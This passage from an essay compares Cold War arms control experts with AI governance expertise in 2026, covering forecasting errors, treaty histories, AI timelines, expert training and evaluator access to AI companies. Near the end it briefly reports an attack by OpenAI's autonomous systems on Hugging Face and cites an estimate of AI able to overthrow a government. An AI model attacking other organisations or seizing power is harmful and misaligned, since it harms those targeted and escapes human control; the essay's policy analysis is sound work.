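They concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Some of their reasoning was weak. When they found no evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines, they suggested that it might already exist in secret. They expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had built fewer than half that many by then.

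Pipes argued that CIA analysts counted weapons while assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The criticism was useful because Soviet military writers did discuss how to win a nuclear war. But those discussions didn't show that Soviet leaders wanted to start one. The CIA reviewed its estimates in 1989 and found that those made since the mid-1970s had usually exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its forces.

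News of the exercise leaked within weeks. Several members then campaigned against the next SALT treaty and later joined Reagan's administration. The Senate never approved the treaty, although the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was the more immediate reason.

### Why the mistakes recurred

Planning for the worst can be sensible when being unprepared would be disastrous, but the missile gap shows what can go wrong when analysts combine several worst-case assumptions. Analysts at the time assumed that the Soviet Union would build as many missiles as it could, that the missiles would strike together, and that Soviet leaders would attack once the odds were good enough. Each assumption might have been defensible, but all of them had to be true for the danger to be as great as the analysts feared.

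Each service's forecast also suited its budget. A high forecast of Soviet missiles supported buying more bombers and missiles for the Air Force, while a low one left more money for the Army and Navy. The Army and Navy forecasts were the most accurate, but they were easy to dismiss because those services so obviously stood to gain from them. When Air Force magazine presented Wohlstetter's argument, it added that American strength "must be overwhelming," which he had not said.

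Secrecy kept people from noticing such biases. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, so RAND saw mainly Air Force figures. Its analysts tested their conclusions by assuming 150 or 250 Soviet missiles and thought this was cautious, not knowing that other agencies expected only 50. Senator Stuart Symington, who led the attack on Eisenhower's missile policy, got some of his information from an executive at the company that built the Atlas missile.

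Experts faced little penalty for raising a false alarm. If the attack never came, they could say that the precautions had prevented it, but if they played down a real threat, they might share the blame for another Pearl Harbor. The missile gap did not end Wohlstetter's career, and McNamara gave him the Pentagon's highest civilian honour in 1965.

### The critics' case against the models

The critics blamed the method itself. *The emergence of cooperation* notes that the economists treated strategy in an ["almost apolitical manner"](Adler), and that some critics made them sound like lesser human beings.

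Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who worked on game theory, argued in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that strategists treated arbitrary numbers as if they were precise. Nobody can observe how often a nuclear crisis leads to war, so any estimate of the probability of war is largely a guess. He also thought that strategists who treated each side's aims as fixed could not ask whether those aims were worth pursuing, or whether the two sides might come to trust each other.

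The political theorist Philip Green argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that strategists hid political judgments inside technical work and then claimed a scientist's authority for the results. Wohlstetter's article is a fair example. He calculated how many bombers might survive an attack, but the danger also depended on whether Soviet leaders would ever risk one, which no calculation could settle.

Wohlstetter replied that game theory had played little part in the studies his critics attacked. R-266, for instance, relied mostly on facts about fuel, distance and cost. Strategists could also reply that disarmers, too, had to guess at Soviet intentions, and that generals would go on making war plans whether or not civilians examined them. These are good reasons to keep calculating, but they leave Green's complaint about authority unanswered, because an engineer's estimate of whether a shelter will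 withstand a blast deserves more trust than the engineer's opinion of what Khrushchev wants.

### Whether the experts reduced the danger overall

No one can precisely weigh the benefits of the experts' work against its harms, because the worst outcome never happened and a small change in its probability could outweigh everything else. Some of the work clearly made accidents less likely. For example, Fred Iklé's research at RAND on unauthorised nuclear explosions helped persuade the government to put electronic locks on weapons. Submarines and protected silos also gave leaders more time to think in a crisis.

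The same experts helped build support for a larger arsenal than the country needed, and Khrushchev's weakness in long-range missiles was probably one reason he sent medium-range ones to Cuba. The experts probably made nuclear war somewhat less likely, but more destructive if it came. Nobody knows whether they reduced the likelihood enough to make that a good trade.

The community was most dependable when people with different employers could check the same evidence. CIA economists used tail numbers to correct the bomber forecast, and satellite evidence corrected the missile forecast. Team B also had access to the evidence, but its organisers chose members who mostly agreed with each other, and they did not set up a third team to ask whether the official estimates were already too high.

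## Did the experts bring about the agreements?

The 1963 and 1972 agreements followed years of expert work, but during those years people also protested against fallout, the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in missiles, and the Vietnam War turned many Americans against military spending. Any of these might have led to an agreement without the experts. Even if an agreement would have come anyway, the experts might have changed its timing or terms.

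### Adler's four steps

*The emergence of cooperation* makes the fullest case that the experts helped bring about the agreements. Adler argues that leaders' expectations about nuclear war depended on theories and models, which the arms controllers supplied. He describes what happened next as a kind of evolution in four steps, and different evidence would count against each step.

1. Experts invented the ideas. This would be wrong if other people already had them. It is weak for the hotline, which a magazine editor was promoting at about the same time as Schelling. It is much stronger for limits on missile defense, which struck Soviet scientists as crazy in 1964 and which the Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted for years.
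2. American politicians selected the ideas. This would be wrong if leaders had already chosen a policy for other reasons and then looked for experts who agreed with it.
3. Institutions kept the ideas alive. This would be wrong if the ideas faded when a president lost interest. The record is mixed. The Joint Chiefs' arms control office survived the change from Johnson to Nixon, and the ABM Treaty lasted for 30 years, but Nixon abolished PSAC. Paul Doty wrote in Daedalus in 1991 that step-by-step reductions had dominated the actual negotiations, although some arms controllers feared that "mindless reductions" could be destabilizing.
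4. The ideas spread to Moscow. This would be wrong if Soviet leaders signed for reasons of their own, and they had several.

The experts could have mattered even if the fourth step is wrong. If they changed what the United States asked for, and the Soviet Union accepted those terms to save money, the experts still helped bring about the treaty.

Much of the evidence for the second step comes from people who took part. Schelling claimed that his Harvard colleagues had reached McNamara's subordinates, and Halperin's memoir is a main source on the 1968 proposal. Adler wrote his article at a Harvard research center that Doty had founded, and he thanked Schelling for comments. These people knew a lot about what happened, but they also had a motive to believe their work had mattered.

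Adler was arguing against structural realism, the theory that the distribution of power between states largely determines how they behave. A structural realist would expect two superpowers that could destroy each other to start cooperating regardless of what their academics wrote. The political scientist Steve Weber, whom Adler cites, thought that nuclear weapons had made the United States and the Soviet Union joint custodians of the international system.

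Knopf (2018) offers a good reply to this in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, although he was writing about a different debate. He separates learning what nuclear weapons do from learning what to do about them. People who agreed on how destructive the weapons were still disagreed about whether to abolish them, keep a stable balance, or seek superiority. The danger gave both governments a reason to do something, but it did not by itself imply that they should leave their cities undefended.

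### Germany and the spread of nuclear weapons

Cameron argues that American leaders used arms control to contain several political problems that might upset the superpowers' dominance or lead to war. He concludes that strategic stability in Schelling's sense was not their main aim, since they kept developing MIRVs and other weapons that made a first strike more tempting.

The first problem was Germany. In *A Constructed Peace*, Trachtenberg sees the question of whether West Germany would get nuclear weapons as central to the Cold War. He thinks Khrushchev threatened West Berlin partly out of fear that West Germany would get them and try to change the postwar borders. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, thought the Soviet Union might treat a West German nuclear force as a reason for war.

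The test ban offered a solution. A country that signed it could not test in the atmosphere, so it would find a bomb much harder to develop. West Germany signed. Trachtenberg describes a "web of understandings" between the two sides, under which the Soviet Union would also leave West Berlin alone and American troops would stay in West Germany more or less permanently.

Cameron's account explains the treaty's timing better than Adler's argument does. The Soviet Union rejected a partial ban in August 1962 and accepted much the same text in July 1963. Scientists made no discovery in between that would explain the change, but according to Cameron, the Cuban missile crisis had persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation was no longer working.

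However, it is hard to prove that leaders made a bargain they did not write down. Scholars still dispute whether West Germany seriously wanted the bomb. In *The Cold War and After*, a discussion of a later Trachtenberg book, Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012) praised his use of the archives, but Jervis doubted his habit of fitting scattered actions into a coherent picture. Jervis wrote that leaders often improvise and follow "confused and contradictory policies." Khrushchev may have had Germany in mind without treating the test ban as a settlement of the German question.

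The second problem was that other countries might get the bomb. McNamara thought as many as seven countries besides West Germany could soon get one, and China tested one in October 1964. This fear explains the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 better than the theory of stable deterrence does. Hedley Bull, who had written one of the founding books of arms control, later observed that the agreements of this period served the superpowers' shared interest in keeping "the existing distribution of power."

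### Nixon's reasons for SALT

Discontent at home was a third problem, and by Cameron's account it mattered most to Nixon. At first he hoped to use nuclear talks to get Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War. That failed, and by late 1970 he had little to show for his foreign policy. Congress was also turning against new weapons while the Soviet Union kept building them. Nixon sped up the missile talks because he needed a success.

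Nixon used the experts' theory to explain why he signed the agreements, but he had signed them for other reasons. He privately shared many of his critics' doubts about the agreements and worried that Americans had lost the will to defend their allies. Yet he told Congress that the agreements reduced "the level of fear by reducing the causes of fear," which Cameron describes as Schelling's argument adapted for a wider audience.

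But the United States first offered to limit missile defenses before Nixon took office, so his political needs do not explain where the offer came from. McNamara proposed the idea to Kosygin in 1967, when the Soviet Union was not asking for it. By 1970 Soviet leaders wanted to stop a technically better American system, and Nixon wanted to stop their missile buildup, so each side had something to trade. The experts had helped make the United States willing to give up missile defenses.

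### Kuklick's case against the strategists

The historian Bruce Kuklick doubts that the strategists influenced policy much. According to a review in Origins of his 2006 book *Blind Oracles*, he finds that Eisenhower disliked abstract theory and paid RAND's thinkers little attention. The Air Force generally ignored their suggestions, except those that helped justify a bigger budget. Many more intellectuals held office under Kennedy, but Kuklick thinks their theories often served to justify decisions and later to excuse them. He concludes that they knew no more than earlier decision-makers.

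Kuklick is especially critical of how Kennedy's advisers explained the Cuban missile crisis. They credited their own good advice for the outcome, but he thinks the Soviet leaders had been bluffing. He also thinks the advisers missed how much Moscow feared American missiles in West Germany. If he and Trachtenberg are right, the strategists had a detailed theory of surprise attack but paid too little attention to the political quarrel that might have led to one.

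Kuklick's argument applies less well to the physicists. According to the review, his book is about RAND, foreign policy scholars, and intellectuals in power such as Rostow and Kissinger. PSAC's scientists checked the weapons laboratories' technical claims for Eisenhower rather than supplying a theory of deterrence.

The missile defense debate also fits poorly with the view that experts mainly tell leaders what they want to hear. On that view, the science advisers who met Johnson in January 1967 should have made it easier for him to approve a defense against the Soviet Union, but none of them recommended one. McNamara wanted that answer and may have picked people likely to give it, but his choice was limited because he had invited every current and former presidential science adviser.

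### Protest, parity and satellites

Knopf studied protests against nuclear testing, against missile defense in the late 1960s, and for a freeze on nuclear weapons in the 1980s. He had taken part in the freeze movement. He found that protest could put arms control on the government's agenda but had little influence on the details once serious negotiations began. If the negotiators reached an agreement, activists could help again by winning support for it in the Senate.

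The test ban fits this pattern. Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as "Atoms for Peace," his plan for sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Protest in the United States and abroad convinced his administration that any talks would have to prioritize ending nuclear tests. PSAC then made a ban look less risky by telling him that he could stop testing without losing the American lead.

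Protest and expertise are harder to separate in the fight over missile defense, because the protesting residents learned some of their arguments from physicists. The Senate vote was so close that almost any influence, including the war, could have been important. Adler also thinks the peace movement helped make room for arms control when scientists who favoured disarmament accepted the smaller goal as a temporary measure.

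Another common explanation for SALT is the Soviet buildup. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009) traces the talks to the fear that the number of Soviet missiles, which was approaching the American total by the late 1960s, would soon exceed it. This is a good explanation for the limits on offensive missiles but a weaker one for the ABM Treaty, because a country worried about more incoming missiles might well build a defense.

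Satellites made it possible to check those limits without inspections. They also affected the terms, since they could be used to count launchers but not warheads. But they cannot have been the main reason for the agreement, because American satellites were already photographing Soviet missile sites in 1961, and for several years neither government proposed a serious limit that relied on them.

These explanations are compatible. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that people with very different goals can support the same agreement if they expect its benefits at different times. A hawk might accept a missile freeze because it stopped Soviet construction immediately, while an arms controller might hope it would lead to a calmer rivalry ten years later.

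### What the failures of Szilard and Bohr show

In a 2022 report on the Manhattan Project scientists, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue that knowledge and fame did not give the scientists political power, and that officials could ignore them because they held no office. Leo Szilard and Niels Bohr were among the people who knew most about nuclear weapons, and both foresaw an arms race. Bohr met Roosevelt and Churchill but did not change their policies. Szilard met James Byrnes in 1945, shortly before Byrnes became secretary of state, and failed to persuade him.

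The arms controllers differed from the wartime scientists in holding office. Halperin could challenge an officer's assumptions inside the Pentagon while the Joint Chiefs were still forming their position, and Wiesner could speak to Kennedy whenever a test ban decision came up. Szilard, by contrast, had one conversation with a politician who barely knew him. The arms controllers had also spent years working out proposals that an official could use, whereas the wartime scientists were trying to influence a decision only weeks or months away.

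But an official position was neither necessary nor sufficient for influence. In 1939 Szilard, who was an outsider then too, drafted the letter, signed by Einstein, that warned Roosevelt about a German bomb and helped to start American research. The government was more willing to listen when he urged it to examine a new weapon than when he asked it not to use one. In 1971 the experts on the SALT delegation had official positions, but Kissinger negotiated without them.

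### The communities nobody studies

Adler chose a case in which governments eventually did much of what the experts wanted. Suppose 20 groups of experts each promote a policy. Governments adopt five of the policies, including three they would have adopted anyway. A historian who studies those five will find that the experts argued for each policy years in advance, knew the right officials and later saw it become law. All five will look like successes, though the experts made a difference in only two. The other 15 groups may leave little for a historian to notice.

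Some studies examine disappointing results. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* uses Adler's and Haas's idea of an epistemic community to study scientists and strategists who supported nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia in the 1990s. Many of the cooperation programs faltered, and people have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests. If they are right, politics should also get some credit for the successes.

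The arms controllers failed to get a complete test ban or to stop MIRV. In *Politics over Promise*, Steven Miller wrote of widespread disappointment after a decade in which negotiators had failed to limit offensive nuclear forces significantly. Many of the same people were involved in these failed efforts as in the successful ones, with similar access to officials, so their work was clearly not enough by itself to produce an agreement.

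### What would have happened without the experts

Without the arms controllers, the government would presumably still have had its own engineers, diplomats and intelligence officers. Some of the ideas would have occurred to other people. In *Emerging Themes in Nuclear Arms Control*, the physicist Ash Carter (1991) wrote that the arms control ideas of 1960 seemed obvious in retrospect, "like all deep ideas." But an idea that arrived five years later might have come too late to be used.

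| | Effect on timing | Effect on terms | Would there have been an agreement without them? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Probably helped talks start sooner, but had little effect on when they succeeded | Moderate, partly by making a complete ban harder to agree on | Probably, though perhaps later | Moderate |
| Hotline, 1963 | A few months at most | Small | Almost certainly | Fairly high |
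| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Probably helped to hold off a large American defense until talks could begin | Large | Probably not one with such low limits | High on the terms, but only moderate on whether there would have been a treaty |

The test ban was mainly a political achievement. Without PSAC, Eisenhower might have listened to the weapons laboratories and refused to open talks in 1958. But the protests against fallout would have continued, and a ban on atmospheric tests would still have been the easiest response to them. The government could monitor much of such a ban without new ideas from outside, since American aircraft had picked up debris from the first Soviet test in 1949.

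The experts may even have made a complete test ban less likely. Edward Teller and Albert Latter gave its opponents a serious technical argument, and the seismologists' revised figures led to years of dispute over inspections. Even without these problems, Kennedy would have had to satisfy a sceptical Senate, so it is far from certain that he could have got a complete ban.

The hotline did not depend on the experts, because the missile crisis had shown both leaders that they needed one, and it was a cheap and fairly obvious solution.

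The experts made the most difference to the ABM Treaty. Without their case against missile defense, Johnson would have had much less reason to resist pressure from the Joint Chiefs and the approaching election, and he might well have started a heavy defense in 1967. The armed forces, contractors and members of Congress would then have had a large program to protect by the time of SALT. Nixon and Brezhnev would probably still have agreed on some limits to offensive missiles, because Nixon wanted to stop the Soviet buildup and Brezhnev wanted recognition as an equal. But they would have been much less likely to limit each country to two small defense sites.

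Other pressures could have led to a looser treaty without the outside scientists, or to the same one several years later. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, had produced some of the most damaging figures on the cost of missile defense. Congress might have rejected a heavy system as too expensive, and Soviet leaders would still have wanted to stop it. But McNamara needed more than Kent's figures to resist the Joint Chiefs, and the scientists gave him support that Johnson could not easily dismiss.

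## How long it took and what that implies for AI

The ABM Treaty came 26 years after Project RAND started work, but only eight years after Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented their paper against missile defense at Udaipur. Counting from RAND suggests that AI safety experts need to start much earlier than counting from Udaipur does.

| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Project RAND starts work, 1946 | Bomber-base study R-266, 1954 | 8 |
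| Project RAND starts work, 1946 | SALT agreements, 1972 | 26 |
| First test ban talks, 1958 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 5 |
| First proposals for a hotline, 1958 | Hotline agreement, 1963 | About 5 |
| Udaipur paper on missile defense, 1964 | ABM Treaty, 1972 | 8 |
| Schelling's first work at RAND, 1957 | SALT agreements, 1972 | 15 |

### Where to start counting

The 26-year figure is too long for most purposes, because RAND spent its early years on bombers and hardly anyone there was thinking about arms control. SALT took 14 years counting from the Surprise Attack Conference of 1958, or five counting from 1967, when McNamara put the case to Kosygin. How long the hotline took is just as ambiguous, since the agreement came about five years after the first proposals but only eight months after the missile crisis.

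The table also leaves out the failures. Diplomats began negotiating a complete test ban in 1958, but governments did not sign one until 1996. An average of the successful cases would therefore make arms control look faster than it was.

### Training, ideas, office and persuasion

Training took the least time, only about a year in John McNaughton's case, but he had already had a career in law. Schelling also had earlier experience. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control*, he began his career at the Bureau of the Budget and the Marshall Plan, the American program to rebuild Europe, so he had seen governments at work before he wrote about how they bargain. A student with no such background might need ten years to reach the same point.

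Forming the ideas took longer. Wohlstetter's team needed nearly three years for R-266, and the main theory of arms control came together between 1958 and 1961. Schelling (1960) wrote in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* that the revolution in thinking about arms control was "barely started," a few months before several of his colleagues took office.

The arms control experts gained influence in government quickly because Kennedy won the 1960 election. If they had been ready in 1957, most of them would still have had to wait until 1961.

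Persuasion was the slowest part. It took four years to get from the Udaipur paper to a proposal the Joint Chiefs would accept, and another four to get a treaty. The invasion of Czechoslovakia, which better-trained experts could not have prevented, delayed the talks by more than a year. Negotiators also had to learn by negotiating. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how American and Soviet officials spent 1964 to 1966 working out an understanding on nuclear sharing in NATO that kept West Germany from gaining control of nuclear weapons and opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

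### How many people it took

The core group was small. The 1960 arms control issue of *Daedalus* had at least 15 contributors, including Henry Kissinger on limited war, the economist Kenneth Boulding on what arms control would mean at home, and the lawyer Louis Sohn on how to enforce it. At the conference that May, about 50 people could review nearly the whole field in two days.

Some of them, such as Edward Teller, were opponents, and some important scientists and officials were not there. A reasonable guess is that 30 to 60 people shaped the main ideas and took them into government, and perhaps 200 more did research or staff work. A few foundations could easily afford to train that many people, but finding 50 who could argue as equals with a general or a laboratory director would be harder.

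### The argument for starting early

The case for training AI experts now depends on four claims:

1. A critical period will come, when governments have to make major decisions about AI quickly.
2. Expertise takes years to develop.
3. Governments cannot buy it quickly once they need it.
4. Officials will use the experts who are ready.

Arms control experts had several chances to influence policy. Protests against fallout helped create one in 1958, the Cuban missile crisis created another, and the missile buildup led to a third in the late 1960s. Experts who missed one could prepare for the next. AI experts might not get a second chance if the technology advances as fast as some forecasters expect.

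The claim that expertise takes years is only partly true. After the American delegation went badly prepared to the Surprise Attack Conference, the *Daedalus* papers took only about 18 months of concentrated work. But their authors could build on a decade of research at RAND, and most already had a profession. Their success supports having lawyers, engineers and economists who can turn to AI quickly more than it supports giving everyone ten years of training in AI policy.

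The Manhattan Project is the best evidence that a government can buy expertise quickly. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022), the American program spent about $15 million in its first three years, under a badly run committee. Once the government was committed, it spent about $1.8 billion over the next three years and built the bomb.

But the project mostly hired physicists who had trained long before. Haste also led to mistakes. The American and Soviet teams each settled too early on a basic centrifuge design for separating uranium, could not get it to work, and gave up. After the war, small teams used relatively minor innovations to make centrifuges about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

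Some ideas may need time. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the example of sawing bombers in half where the other side's spy planes could see the pieces, which allowed verification without letting inspectors into a base. Ord thinks people come up with such ideas only after thinking about a subject for quite a long time. Extra people hired by a government during a crisis will not have had those years of thinking.

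The weakest claim is that officials will use prepared experts. Kennedy used them, but Kissinger negotiated around his own delegation, and the arms controllers inside the Pentagon did little to stop MIRV when they had the chance. Someone who trains AI experts should therefore ask who will hire them and what happens if the next president is not interested.

### How much time AI forecasters expect

Many forecasters now think a critical period could come very soon. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that is better at AI research than the best human teams to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They were responding mainly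 to an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, on the current path, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

Others expect more time. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He sees about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), puts that chance above 50 percent. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that transforms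 the world, with an 80 percent interval of three to 100 years.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a good objection to the earliest dates. METR's measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research does not show that the resulting systems would soon master every other field, since they might first need data that takes a long time to collect. But *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters, the public and most AI experts expected too little. It would therefore be unwise to plan only for the late dates.

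These are forecasts about technology, and governments may face their most important decisions earlier. In 1963 a crisis rather than a new weapon created the political opening.

### A critical period in 3 years or in 14

If a critical period came in late 2029, three years from now, the AI safety field would have less time than any row of the table shows, and about as much as the arms controllers spent on their main theory. It would have fourteen years if the period came at Erdil's median date, which is about the time from the Surprise Attack Conference to SALT.

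Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, the field will be short of people rather than money, because there will be little time to train anyone. Detailed plans that use existing techniques would then be especially valuable. If automation comes in 2035 or 2045, reaching students, backing politicians in junior offices and building up AI safety work in China look better. The table applies similar reasoning to the two cases here.

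| Investment | Critical period in 3 years | Critical period in 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching AI to experienced lawyers, diplomats and engineers | Pays off within a year or two | Pays off if they keep up with the field |
| Drafting agreements and emergency plans | Very useful | Needs frequent revision |
| Research on verification | Useful if it relies mostly on existing tools | Very useful, with time to test new methods |
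| Unofficial talks with Chinese experts | May provide contacts for a crisis | Leaves time to change minds |
| Student programs and doctorates | Mostly too late | Very useful |
| Junior government careers | Mostly too late | Some people will have become senior |

Growth also matters much more over 14 years than over three. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates, a field of 100 people would grow to about 130 to 195 after three years and about 380 to 2,270 after 14. The highest figure assumes that growth stays at 25 percent for all 14 years, which is unlikely.

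Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so a funder has to weigh the chance that slow work will arrive too late. Suppose a training program produces its benefits at the start of 2029 and is worthless if an intelligence explosion comes first. On Erdil's estimate, it keeps about 80 percent of its value, so it beats an immediate project if it would be at least 1.25 times as valuable without that risk. On Kokotajlo's estimate, it would have to be more than twice as valuable. A person's best option is often several times as valuable as the next one, in which case both estimates favor the same choice.

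Ord guessed from this reasoning that if an option takes five to ten years and looks best at first, it would still be best about half the time after allowing for the risk of being late. But Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five. Someone who agrees with Patel should put much less into doctorates and much more into people who are already useful.

### Whether AI could do some of the experts' work

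AI tools might weaken the third claim, that governments cannot buy expertise quickly. Patel cites Anthropic's report that its Claude model was leading more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. A system that can do this could presumably redo much of the arithmetic in R-266 in days. Forethought points out that once an AI can do a job, an organisation can run as many copies as it can pay for, without finding or training them. A funder might then do better to save some money for running AI researchers than to spend it all on training people.

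Wohlstetter's most important step was to change the question the Air Force had asked. Ord sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions in mathematics. Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in the field, without being able to ask such questions. His reply is strong for mathematics and AI research, where problems are often already well defined, but weaker for policy, where a correct answer to the wrong question could leave a bomber force exposed.

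AI would also mainly speed up the parts of the work that were already fast. A student could learn the background in months instead of a year, and an analyst could test a hundred versions of a treaty. But arms control also depended on Mikhail Millionshchikov being willing to argue with generals in Moscow, and on McNamara having science advisers whom Johnson would believe. Better calculations might have helped both men a little. The same tools also help AI companies move faster, so the experts could save a year of work and still have less time than before.

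### How long expertise lasts

Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly. Lifland and colleagues had published their previous forecasts in August, less than three months before METR's report. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up that the report implied. Anyone who had learned the subject from those forecasts would have needed to relearn part of it by November.

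New evidence sometimes surprised nuclear experts too, as earthquake data did in 1959, but Schelling's 1960 argument about vulnerable missiles still applied in 1972. Someone training for a critical period 14 years away should probably spend less time on current AI models and more on things that change slowly, such as how agencies reach decisions, how negotiators trade concessions and how people evade inspections.

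Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) makes a more general version of this argument. People see distant problems poorly, so specific research done decades early may address the wrong risk and be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. Education, political influence and new recruits keep their value better because people can redirect them. Ord makes an exception for research in which each step depends on the one before, since adding more people at the end cannot make up for a late start.

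Expertise is also lost when people leave the field. If 100 people finish their training and one in ten of those remaining leaves each year, 73 are left after three years but only 23 after 14. Many of the arms controllers had university posts, so they could stay in the field while the government was not listening. AI experts who train long before anyone wants their expertise will need similar jobs, or many will have left by then.

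The United States has already lost some of its arms control expertise, partly through ACDA's decline and its closure in 1999. By the 2020s other organisations were trying to pass on what the older negotiators knew. *Negotiating Stability* (Cortino, 2025) describes a program for 20 early- and mid-career participants at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Each group of four studied one treaty and briefed the other groups alongside someone who had helped negotiate it.

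Cortino's group studied the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which limited deployed American and Russian warheads. Little had been written about it, so the group interviewed people connected with the negotiations. They found out that the treaty had been something of a consolation prize for Russia after the United States left the ABM Treaty, which they would not have learned from the text of the agreement. Many of the people they interviewed were still working or only semi-retired. A group studying SALT today would find few negotiators left to interview.

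## AI governance expertise in 2026 compared with the Cold War community

AI governance in 2026 has research institutes, government scientists, routes into office and unofficial talks with a rival power, as arms control did in the early 1960s. The field probably has more money than arms control had then. But AI companies control most of the evidence, and its experts do not share a theory of what would make the world safer.

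### Research institutes

RAND now studies AI, including how remotely operated automated laboratories might help people who want to cause harm. University centers that work on nuclear weapons also study AI. One of them, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, brought more than 100 experts to Asilomar, California, in April 2026 to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. By comparison, about 50 people attended the arms control conference of May 1960.

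These institutes lack the inside information that made RAND a good place to learn. Wohlstetter's team could visit bomber bases and read the Air Force's plans, but a researcher at a university or think tank usually cannot examine an unreleased AI model or find out how a company trained it. The closest equivalent to RAND in the 1950s may therefore be the safety team of an AI company, whose members can see secret systems and argue with the people who build them. However, they are less independent than RAND's analysts were, because they have to criticise their employer's product rather than a customer's plans.

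Companies can also hire away people trained at other institutions. Shaw and colleagues report that some leading laboratories have begun recruiting staff to think about the security consequences of their models, but that few people are qualified and competition for them is strong.

### Government scientists in London and Washington

The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and studies ways to reduce their risks. It recently compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, whose weights companies keep private. It found that the best open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Governments need an independent source like this to learn how fast dangerous abilities spread, because the companies have a stake in the answer.

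The institute can also reach the prime minister directly. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. PSAC had similar access to Eisenhower, though its advice was usually private.

The UK's AI Security Institute has relied largely on companies' willingness to cooperate. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as having to proceed carefully as calls for regulation grow. Companies are also contributing to other public work on AI risks. The government's October plan put £415 million into four security programs, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). A minister who wants to regulate the two companies may worry about losing their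 help.

The American counterpart is in worse shape. Chris Fall, who directed the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The center has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called the center "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

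According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), officials had also recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, a request that raised concerns about the center's independence. The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) reported to the White House too, so the arrangement is not necessarily bad. But PSAC's members had university posts to fall back on, while the center's staff work for the government full time.

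In June the House Science Committee approved a bill that would put the center into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a law would help, but ACDA was also established by law and still lost influence when presidents lost interest.

Independent scientific advice to the American government is probably the weakest part of AI governance today. Many of the leading AI companies are American, so Washington has more power over them than any other government. Yet it seems to have less independent advice about them than Eisenhower had about the weapons laboratories. An October 2026 Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, argued that rebuilding the government's expertise "must start now."

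### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have partly filled the gap. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised them "employee-like access" at his company on 12 September, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, another AI company.

In October, Anthropic gave company equipment, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams to six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator. In November, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of these arrangements.

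| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | A few models, selected tests and past transcripts | Selected models, training records and monitoring data |
| What the company can remove from reports | Information in set categories, with Anthropic deciding what falls into them | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable |
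| What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified | Which requests for access OpenAI refused | How redactions affected its conclusions |

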